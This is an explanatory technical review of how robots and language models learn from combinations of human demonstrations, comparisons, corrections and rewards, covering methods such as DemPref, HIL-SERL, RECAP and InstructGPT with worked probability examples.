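| People save scarce demonstrations | Demonstrations come later with a limit than without one |
| People avoid laborious demonstrations | Slow controls lead to fewer demonstrations, starting with the first attempts |
| People judge successes and show after failures | More marks and fewer demonstrations at 80 percent success, in every third of the lesson |
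| Some tasks need showing | More early demonstrations for the edible items than for the target |

An extra group should teach an arm that moves only when asked, as the drone mostly did. If these teachers give most of their rewards late but reward the same proportion of attempts throughout, the shortage of early attempts is enough to explain the timing. If they reward a larger proportion of attempts towards the end, that would make Kaochar and colleagues' idea that people save reward for fine-tuning more plausible.

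The three differences between groups produce eight combinations. With 16 people in each, or 128 in all, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation from any one difference. Detecting an equally large interaction, such as people on a budget saving demonstrations only when the controls are slow, would take about four times as many people. The larger sample would be worthwhile because that interaction is the most natural explanation for why the arm's teachers gave feedback first when people elsewhere began by telling or showing.

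## A robot that infers one goal from demonstrations and comparisons

A robot could help its owner decide whether to demonstrate or judge next by asking for a demonstration first and then asking about whatever the demonstration left unclear. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this kind called DemPref. The robot learns roughly what the person wants from one or more demonstrations, then shows them pairs of movements and asks which is better. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) presented an earlier version.

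### Two goals and two signals

Both signals update a single belief. Suppose the coffee robot is considering two goals, one in which the rug matters and one in which it does not, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The owner then demonstrates the detour. If 60 percent of owners would do this when the rug matters and 20 percent when it does not, Bayes' rule gives the first goal a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

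Next, the robot shows one trip across the rug and one around it, and the owner prefers the trip around. If owners give this answer 90 percent of the time when the rug matters and 40 percent when it does not, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.4} = 0.87.$$

The demonstration multiplies the odds by 3, and the answer multiplies them by 2.25. The order of the two signals does not affect the result.

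### From a demonstration to a first belief

DemPref does this for a continuous range of goals. The designers choose a list of features, such as the gripper's height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. Φ(ξ) stands for the feature values of a movement ξ, and the movement's total reward is R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ), where the weights ω say how much each feature matters. The robot has to learn the weights. After the demonstrations, its belief is

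$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \Phi(\xi)\Big)\, P(\omega),$$

where β_D is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. Each answer then multiplies the belief by the probability that a person with those weights would give it:

$$P(\text{prefer } \xi_1 \mid \omega) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)} + e^{R(\xi_2)}}.$$

In one version, people can also answer "about equal". With the settings that Bıyık and colleagues used, someone who sees two equally good movements gives this answer 46 percent of the time and picks each movement 27 percent of the time.

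The formula for the first belief can lose a lot of information because it leaves out the comparison with everything else the person could have done. The robot therefore favours any weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if they give another route a higher one. In the earlier coffee example with points, the detour earned 4 points whether or not the rug mattered, so seeing it would leave the robot at even odds under this formula, instead of the 89 percent that the full formula gave with β = 1.

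### Asking questions that people can answer

Volume removal, an older way to choose questions, picks the question whose answer the robot can least predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a person to compare two identical movements is an optimal question by this standard. The robot can't predict the answer, but only because the person has no reason to choose either option.

DemPref instead chooses the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

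$$\text{information} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big].$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With two possible answers, it is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's goal, so it is high when the person finds the question hard.

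The table compares three questions the coffee robot could ask after the demonstration, when it is 75 percent sure that the rug matters.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first trip, if the rug matters / does not | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same trip twice | 50% / 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The pair in the example above | 90% / 40% | 0.769 | 0.594 | 0.175 |
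| A pair that separates the goals better | 90% / 10% | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |

Volume removal would choose the first question, and DemPref would choose the third.

The robot can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking questions. The designers assign each question a penalty in bits, for example for the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 bits, the robot would ask the third question but not the second. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot needs to look only one question ahead to make this decision. Because answers overlap in what they reveal, a series of questions never provides more information than the total its questions would provide separately, so if no single question is worth asking, no series is either. It is harder for the designers to decide how many bits a minute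 of someone's time is worth.

According to another theorem, collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse order, because the robot can tailor its questions to a demonstration it has already seen. This argument is sound for a single question but has a gap for several, because DemPref picks the best question one at a time, and a series chosen this way is not always the best series. Simulations on four tasks support the theorem, but the advantage of starting with demonstrations was small.

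The theorem also assumes that the owner would give the same demonstration at any time, but an owner who has watched the robot fail may choose a more useful one.

### Simulations and user studies

In simulations, a single demonstration greatly reduced the number of questions the robot needed. Bıyık and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after one demonstration and ten questions. Without the demonstration, the robot needed 30 questions to match them as closely in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch robot arm.

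Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse for the arm. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the arm result to the quality of its demonstrations, which are harder to produce. The shortcut in the formula may also have contributed. Each extra demonstration shifts the belief further towards weights that give the demonstrations a high score, and these may not be the true weights even if the demonstrations are perfect.

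Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They steered the arm from a keyboard. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions. They rated the DemPref robot as significantly better at the task and significantly preferred DemPref for future use.

The researchers chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated teacher would get similar results from both systems. The difference is therefore probably due to how badly real people steer the arm, and several participants complained about the controls. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal. They had learned to give so much weight to avoiding the block that they stayed away when the block was closer to them than in training.

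People did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). This version still used volume removal to choose its questions, and it took about 45 seconds to generate each one, so people waited about 11 minutes in total for 15 questions. One participant also found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

Two further studies compared volume removal with information gain. Fifteen people answered questions about driving and about a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the real arm. For each task, people answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. For driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the final behaviour the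 robot learned from these questions.

Bıyık and colleagues cite later work by Habibian and colleagues (2021), which found that easy questions may mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood what it has already learned. An owner who gets another question about rugs, for example, may think the robot did not learn from the demonstration.

Comparisons also take time to answer, because people have to watch two movements before choosing. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes a later method in which people watch one movement and comment on it in their own words. This method learned almost twice as fast in real time as pairwise comparison. Part of the benefit comes from what people choose to comment on, which also shows what they care about.

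### When both signals share a mistake

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for any given goal, the errors in the two signals are independent. Suppose the owner does not mind coffee on the rug but wrongly believes that a cable runs under it and could trip the robot. The robot should take the straight route. But because of the imaginary cable, the owner will demonstrate the detour and will probably also prefer it in the comparison.

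If this mistake explains every detour demonstrated by owners who do not mind the rug, and 90 percent of these mistaken owners then prefer the trip around the rug, the answer is equally likely under both goals. The probability that the rug matters should therefore stay at 0.75. The robot that multiplies the likelihoods gets 0.87 because it treats the answer as new evidence. Each likelihood can still be correct, since 20 percent of all owners who do not mind the rug may demonstrate the detour and 40 percent may prefer it.

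Asking more questions of this kind makes the robot more confident but gives it no new information. After five answers, it would be 99.4 percent sure that the rug matters, though it should still be only 75 percent sure. It would learn more by asking about a rug in another room, where the owner does not suspect a cable.

DemPref also treats demonstrations as independent of one another, but a teacher might choose the second demonstration to show what the first left out.

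A gap in the robot's model can have the same effect as a mistake by the person. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this with 500 simulated people who cared to different degrees about an arm's height and its distances from a bowl and a ball. Each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. When DemPref had all three features, it beat Mehta and Losey's own method, which had none of them. When one feature was missing, DemPref did worse, and its behaviour deteriorated as it received more answers, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) likewise notes that corrections are hard to interpret when the robot cannot adequately represent what the person wants.

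A second kind of signal is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach across a table. All their demonstrations will stop short of the goal, so more demonstrations will only confirm the error. But they can still compare two movements that go all the way across.

### A requested choice and unrequested praise

A robot must interpret individual signals before it can combine them. Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, an approach they call *reward-rational choice*. The approach also needs a *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score.

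| Signal | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two movements shown | The chosen movement |
| Demonstration | Every possible movement | The demonstrated movement |
| Correction | Every push the person could give the arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
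| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

Jeon and colleagues use almost the same formula for comparisons and for reward, but the robot has less information when it learns from reward. It selects both options when it requests a comparison, whereas it can't observe what a person expected when they give reward at will.

In the coffee example, a wide detour earned 2 points, a short one 4 and crossing the rug 0. With β = 1, an owner who expected the robot to cross the rug will praise a wide detour 88 percent of the time, while one who expected the short detour will praise it only 12 percent of the time. If the robot instead asked the owner to compare the wide detour with either of the other routes, the answer would not depend on what the owner had expected.

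With comparisons, the robot also doesn't have to work out which action a "good" refers to or what silence means. But a comparison shows only which movement is better, and the owner may dislike both. Owners can also use unrequested reward to respond to something the robot would never have asked about. DemPref's results therefore do not show how well demonstrations combine with ordinary praise. Hsiung and colleagues describe IRL-TAMER, a system that combines the two by learning first from demonstrations and then from evaluative feedback.

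### Choosing a signal is itself evidence

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying the signals' likelihoods, as DemPref does. They point out that this makes sense when the robot decides which signal it will receive. If the person decides, the robot should also consider why the person chose that signal over the others.

Suppose the robot has just crossed the rug, and the owner can either comment or take the controls and demonstrate. In this invented example, owners who care about the rug take the controls half the time, and owners who don't care take them one time in ten. Taking the controls therefore multiplies the odds that the rug matters by 5, before the owner has shown anything. If the owner then demonstrates the detour, the odds triple, and the two steps together raise the probability from 50 to 94 percent. If the robot had requested the same demonstration, the probability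 would rise only to 75 percent.

Jeon and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated world with lava, where a person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so the sensible choice was to switch the robot off. A robot that considered that the person had chosen not to correct it became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the path instead of switching the robot off, and from this the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered.

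This reasoning misleads the robot if people choose signals for other reasons. An owner may take the controls because steering is fun. If owners are equally likely to do this whether or not they care about the rug, the correct probability after the detour is still 75 percent, and a robot that arrives at 94 percent is overconfident. In the simulations, the robot's beliefs and behaviour were clearly worse when it wrongly assumed that the choice was considered. Jeon and colleagues advise ignoring the choice of signal if a person seems bad at choosing. People in the salad experiment tended to match their signals to the robot's performance, but a robot would have to check whether its own owner does.

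### A separate reliability for each signal

The same person may be clumsy with a joystick and very good at comparing routes. A robot that assumes one β for both signals can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose an owner who cares about the rug crosses it by accident during a demonstration, then prefers the detour in a comparison. Starting from even odds, with the points in the coffee example and only these two routes, the robot would conclude:

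| Assumed reliability | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 for both signals | 2% | 14% |
| β = 0.25 for demonstrations, 3 for comparisons | 30% | 99% |

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β separately for each signal and studied how this affects a robot that chooses which signal to request. The robot uses its estimate of β both to choose a signal and to interpret the response. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for the off switch. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three signals performed worse mainly because it chose its requests poorly. In another simulation, where demonstrations were the most reliable signal and the robot overestimated β for all three, it performed worse mainly because it misinterpreted the responses.

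Comparisons have an advantage at low β because someone who demonstrates almost at random chooses from a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little about the goal. In a comparison, the robot can limit the person to two routes that distinguish between goals.

These findings are compatible with the theorem that demonstrations should come first, because the theorem only compares different orders of the same signals and does not show that a demonstration is worth requesting at all. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best request early on and comparisons were best later, but the simulated people never made mistakes. If an owner handles the joystick badly, the robot may do best to start with comparisons.

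Ghosal and colleagues tested their approach with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The robot interpreted the signals for each reward function using reliabilities fitted to the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the robot could choose between the two types of signal.

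Seven people is a very small sample, and the method requires people to teach goals that the robot already knows. Owners might find it odd to start by teaching a new robot a goal they don't have. A low β is also a poor substitute for knowing what kind of mistakes a person makes. In simulations, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense part of an experience, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

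### One model for several signals

Designers don't always know which features matter, so Mehta and Losey's method trains a neural network to score the robot's states directly, without a list of features. For every signal, the network learns to score what the person chose higher than the alternatives. For a demonstration, the alternatives are slightly distorted copies of the same movement. For a correction, they are the robot's original movement and distorted copies of the corrected one. For a preference comparison, the only alternative is the movement the person rejected. The method adds up the training errors from all three signals, and the robot then plans the movement with the highest score.

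In simulations with six inputs in total, two of each of the three kinds worked significantly better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table. Each person used the new method and three others, with six inputs per method. The new method came significantly closer to the ideal movement than two of the others on every task. It came significantly closer than the third, a form of behavioural cloning, on one task.

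Participants rated the new method as the best learner, but they did not significantly prefer it to behavioural cloning for future use. Their answers about whether they liked giving different types of feedback also did not differ significantly between methods. The two methods that people liked less took over 15 minutes instead of about ten, which may explain some of the preference. With two of the other methods, people could have corrected part of a movement, but they kept demonstrating the whole task because the robot's attempts were so far off.

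What the robot learns depends heavily on which alternatives it compares a demonstration with. If the alternatives are slightly distorted copies of the demonstration, the robot will treat every detail as intentional. It will infer that an owner who went north around the rug for no particular reason dislikes going south. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares demonstrations with random behaviour instead. This avoids overinterpreting small details, but in the coffee example it might teach the robot only that carrying a cup to the table is better than wandering about. The general rule is that the robot's policy should be closer to what the person chose than to what they could have chosen instead. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* extends this rule to other signals, including sketches and videos of people doing the task themselves.

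Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, most of which involved walking robots or driving. They treated ratings, which scored one stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10, as a different kind of feedback from comparisons. Descriptions of which kinds of states and actions were good generally worked best, although demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. But each simulated description was the average true reward of a group of similar states and actions, and the learner received 10,000 of them. People could not supply descriptions like these, so the results are a poor guide to which feedback robots should ask their owners for.

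*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete set of comparisons, answered without error, leaves fewer reward functions possible than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank routes with different starting points. Because the result assumes every possible comparison is available, it does not mean that a single comparison is more informative than a single demonstration.

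*MAVRL* (2026) points out that most systems that use several signals still use demonstrations only to get started and then learn from preferences. *MAVRL* instead infers one reward function from all the signals together, with a separate likelihood for each type. A demonstration can then count as evidence whenever it arrives, but joint inference does not by itself solve the problem of shared mistakes.

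Some signals do not involve the robot's movements. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets people correct a robot either by pushing it or by moving things around it. If someone rolled up a rug and the coffee robot treated that as a correction, it could learn to go around the next rug.

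## Demonstration and reward in current robot and language model training

DemPref treats demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about a single goal. Developers of large robot and language models usually assign the two signals separate roles in advance. They first train the model to copy demonstrations, then to earn more reward. The model does not infer why a teacher chose one signal over the other.

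### HIL-SERL: one operator who shows, corrects and defines success

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting memory into a computer motherboard and fitting a timing belt over pulleys. An operator first steers the arm with a 3D mouse to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The operator defines success through these examples, which the software uses to train a classifier that recognises from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot then receives a positive reward when the classifier detects completion and otherwise nothing, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper, so the operator does not score its attempts.

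Next, the operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and the robot starts to practise. The operator watches and takes over when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from, then hands back control. Takeovers are long and frequent at first and become shorter and rarer until the robot no longer needs them.

The system stores demonstrations separately from the robot's own experience, and adds takeovers to both stores. Half of every training batch comes from each store, so with 3,000 demonstrated steps and 30,000 practice steps, each demonstrated step is ten times as likely to appear in a batch as each practice step. Rather than simply copying the demonstrations, the robot learns by a method related to Q-learning. It values a person's actions and its own by the reward that follows, so it can abandon the operator's technique for a better one.

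Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning. For most tasks, the imitation learner copied both demonstrations and takeovers, and had as many episodes and about as many takeovers as HIL-SERL. The table shows results for five of the tasks and the overall average.

| Task | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
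| Insert memory | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s | 1.5 h |
| Clip a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s | 1.25 h |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s | 2 h |
| Fit a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s | 6 h |
| Flip an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s | 1 h |
| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s | – |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a robot that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The gap between the two learners is still far too large to be chance. Both had similar human data, so most of the gap is probably due to the reward.

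Discounting later rewards makes the robot faster than its teacher, but it can also make the robot ignore what the teacher was trying to show. Suppose the coffee robot's classifier checks only whether the cup is on the table, and the discount factor is 0.95. The discounted reward is 0.95³ = 0.86 for the four-step route across the rug and 0.95⁵ = 0.77 for the six-step detour. The robot will learn to cross the rug even if every demonstration went around it. To prevent this, the owner would have to make the reward depend on whether the robot crosses the rug.

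Luo and colleagues also tested three of the tasks without human takeovers. With no demonstrations either, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, it succeeded 48 percent of the time at inserting memory, never at fitting the dashboard panel and always at flipping the object. The extra demonstrations therefore could not replace takeovers on the first two tasks. On flipping, which is hard to correct midway, demonstrations and reward were enough for perfect performance. Demonstrations alone were not enough, and adding more did not help, since imitation succeeded 47 percent of the time with 20 and 46 percent with 200.

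Newer systems keep this arrangement. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, a robot arm starts with 20 successful demonstrations and then practises while a person corrects it.

### RECAP: reward as a label on actions

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses demonstration and reward to improve a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. People then demonstrate one task, such as making espresso, by remote control. Next, the robot attempts the task itself, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. The developers retrain the model on all the data collected so far and can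 repeat the process.

The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. A separate network, the *value function*, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 50 and, ten steps later, 30. The prediction fell by 20 in ten steps, so the advantage of those steps is +10. If the prediction had risen to 60, the advantage would have been −20. These estimates make it possible to trace a failed espresso to a bad grip at the start, even though a person judged the attempt only at the end.

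RECAP then trains the model by imitation again. The software labels each action's advantage "positive" or "negative", and the model learns to reproduce both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, the model always receives the label "positive".

Expert corrections get a positive label whatever the value function predicts, which assumes that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues themselves doubt this, because taking over disrupts the task, and even experts vary in quality and can't easily teach subtle things such as speed.

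Suppose the coffee robot is about to step onto the rug, and the owner takes the controls and steers it north. What the robot learns depends on the designer:

| How the designer treats the takeover | What the robot learns |
| --- | --- |
| As a fixed penalty | Its last moves were bad |
| As a correct action (RECAP) | Going north here is right |
| As experience to value by its reward (HIL-SERL) | Going north gets the cup to the table, but more slowly than crossing the rug |

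Bıyık criticises the fixed penalty, common in earlier work, because it discards how the person corrected the robot. He proposes learning from when people step in and when they don't. An owner who takes over only at the edge of the rug shows what the problem is and, by leaving the robot alone for the rest of the trip, suggests that the rest was fine.

RECAP's gains were largest on the hardest tasks. Compared with the model trained only on demonstrations for the task, the final model completed more than twice as many espressos and loads of varied laundry per hour, with about half as many failures. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except varied laundry. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), reports that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. The two accounts can't both be right, because if failures halved to under 10 percent, the demonstration-only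 model already succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, and that rate couldn't have doubled.

Some of the improvement came without human corrections. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised its hourly output by 50 percent. On a stricter version of the task, which required the shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts each raised the success rate to 97 percent. Assembling boxes was harder. Each round included 600 attempts without human takeovers and 360 with them, and output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

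The final model was trained on more data than the demonstration-trained model, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of reward from that of extra practice. But Amin and colleagues also gave the same T-shirt data to two other reinforcement learning methods, which barely improved on the demonstration-trained model. The improvement therefore depended on how the designers combined the data, not just on the data themselves.

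Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to define new behaviours, corrections to refine them and practice to perfect them. In a follow-up (2026), the company uses reward for the most precise parts of a task, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

### InstructGPT: example answers, then rankings

Language models learn from written answers instead of movements. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT.

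| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying example answers | 12,725 | An answer |
| Training a reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine of the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

A *prompt* is the text a user gives the model. The contractors wrote somewhat fewer answers than the number in the table, because the researchers made several training examples from some answers. Each ranking also gives several comparisons, with six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine.

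The *reward model* is a network that learns to give higher scores to answers that people rank higher. It uses the same formula as DemPref, so if one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 73 percent. In the last stage, InstructGPT wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning trained InstructGPT to write answers that scored higher.

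The researchers also penalised InstructGPT for moving away from the model that had copied the example answers. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the ideal result is

$$P_{\text{final}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{copied}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\text{score}/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the copying model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, and the rarer answer scores one point higher. With λ = 0.5, the rarer answer's share rises from 10 to 45 percent. The demonstrations limit what the reward can achieve, because if the copying model never gave the better answer, that answer's share would stay at zero regardless of its score.

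Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. Models trained only on the example answers did better than GPT-3 but worse than InstructGPT.

### Fewer signals come from people

Developers still tend to put demonstrations first. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a model that learns to reason typically first copies worked solutions, sometimes learns directly from preference comparisons, and then does reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. A verifiable reward is an environment reward that comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, so nobody has to judge each answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts as predominant at the current frontier, including for reasoning and agents.

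The demonstrations need not come from people either. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 46,000 maths problems with solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and used a program to check the trained models' answers. In robotics, *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) replaces new human demonstrations with an automated teacher that can read the exact positions of objects in a simulator. When the teacher fails, a language model inspects the log and images.

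| System | Source of demonstrations | Source of reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | Contractors | A model trained on contractors' rankings |
| HIL-SERL | An operator | A classifier trained on the operator's examples |
| RECAP | Remote operators | People's labels for each attempt |
| Limozin and colleagues | Another language model | An automatic check of the answer |
| *SynthDemo-RL* | An automated teacher | A simulator |

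People still contribute indirectly to the last two systems, for example through the maths problems and the original robot demonstrations. Some methods also derive rewards from human writing. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) describes several in which a model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if that reasoning helps it predict the next part of a text. One of them, RLP, does this during initial training, before any separate demonstration stage.

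Developers can use these published methods to automate both demonstration and reward when a program can check the result. The methods don't indicate how much of the data behind today's commercial models comes from people, especially for tasks with no automatic check.

### Reward needs an occasional success

Demonstrations usually come first because an agent that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. Suppose the coffee robot chooses six moves at random. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 36 end at the table, so it succeeds about once in 114 attempts. If the table is ten squares away instead of four and the robot has twelve moves, only 144 of about 16.8 million sequences work, or about one in 116,508. If the robot instead copies a demonstration and gets each of the twelve moves right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole sequence correctly in about 28 percent of attempts.

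A common training method for language models illustrates the problem. The model answers the same question several times, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in eight is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the right answer gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

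| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that teach something |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.9% (the random coffee robot) | 6.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run that got stuck. A fairly small model had to fix real software bugs, and only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test. The developers stabilised the training, but the average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. The lack of practice problems, of which there were only about 280, made things worse.

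This explanation implies that an agent can skip demonstrations if it already succeeds sometimes. The language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites it as evidence that a model can learn to reason well from verifiable rewards without first copying worked solutions. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model's developers found that reward alone made training slow and produced badly structured answers that mixed languages. Checking the final answer does not reward clear writing, but a demonstration shows the model how the whole answer should be written.

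Demonstrations can harm performance. In *VisionThink* (2025), a model that interprets images did better when it went straight to reinforcement learning than when it first copied 2,000 or 8,000 examples generated by another model. *VisionThink* attributes this to the narrow range of those examples. However, the model had already learned from a much broader set of demonstrations, so the result is evidence only against adding a further stage of poor demonstrations.

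Easier tasks can also provide the first successes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a map with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked it for the route from the centre to the end of one branch. The model never succeeded, and four reinforcement learning methods failed to help, including three with features meant for such situations. When half the training problems had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard ones as well, without demonstrations. Some easier problems, however, taught it habits that failed on the hard maps. With only two branches, it learned to explore two and then guess, and with branches only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

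### Mixing the signals from the start

If an agent needs both demonstrations and reward, it seems natural to use them together. Limozin and colleagues compared the usual order with five methods that mix worked solutions into reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over maths benchmarks, with a different set for each model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
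| Demonstrations only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Demonstrations, then reward | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Earlier papers had found that the mixed methods worked better, but many of those papers had compared them with models weakened by software bugs. The most damaging bug made the training program ignore all but the first part of each batch of demonstrations.

The difference was greatest for Llama, which was weaker at maths to begin with. After copying solutions, it received about 60 percent of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves never passed 30 percent in 500 steps. This fits the exploration argument well, because a model that rarely succeeds learns little from the reward half of the mixture. The study covered only maths and fairly small models, and did not test mixing after a demonstration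 stage. One mixed method also did better on questions outside maths.

The evidence from robots is less consistent. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) removed the initial demonstration stage for a pick-and-place task and mixed the demonstrations into reinforcement learning instead. Even after several million steps in simulation, the robot never succeeded in the real world. By contrast, *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) combined reinforcement learning with behavior cloning from a buffer that started with ten demonstrations. This method averaged 93 percent success on simulated tasks, compared with 70 percent for copying ten demonstrations and 89 percent for copying 100.

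HIL-SERL also mixes demonstration and reward. The operator demonstrates first, but the robot has no separate stage for copying the demonstrations. Q-learning can learn from anyone's actions, so the robot has successes to learn from at the start, even while its own attempts fail. Methods that compare a model's own answers with one another lack this advantage. The order of the stages therefore matters less than whether the learner can use someone else's successes.

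A good demonstration stage should also leave the learner room to explore. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed this stage to keep the model's answers more varied. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model scored 58.7 percent, compared with 53.7 percent without the change. It also outscored several methods that mixed demonstration and reward from the start.

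### Judges who do not see the learner change

The HIL-SERL operator defines success, demonstrates the task, watches the robot improve and steps in where it fails. InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers in separate stages, mostly for different prompts. Contractors had written 89 percent of the prompts for example answers, while customers had written 80 percent of the prompts for rankings. A contractor ranking answers to a customer's question had therefore usually not tried to answer it. This may have made the rankings worse, since students in the 2011 pilot seemed to give better feedback after attempting a task themselves.

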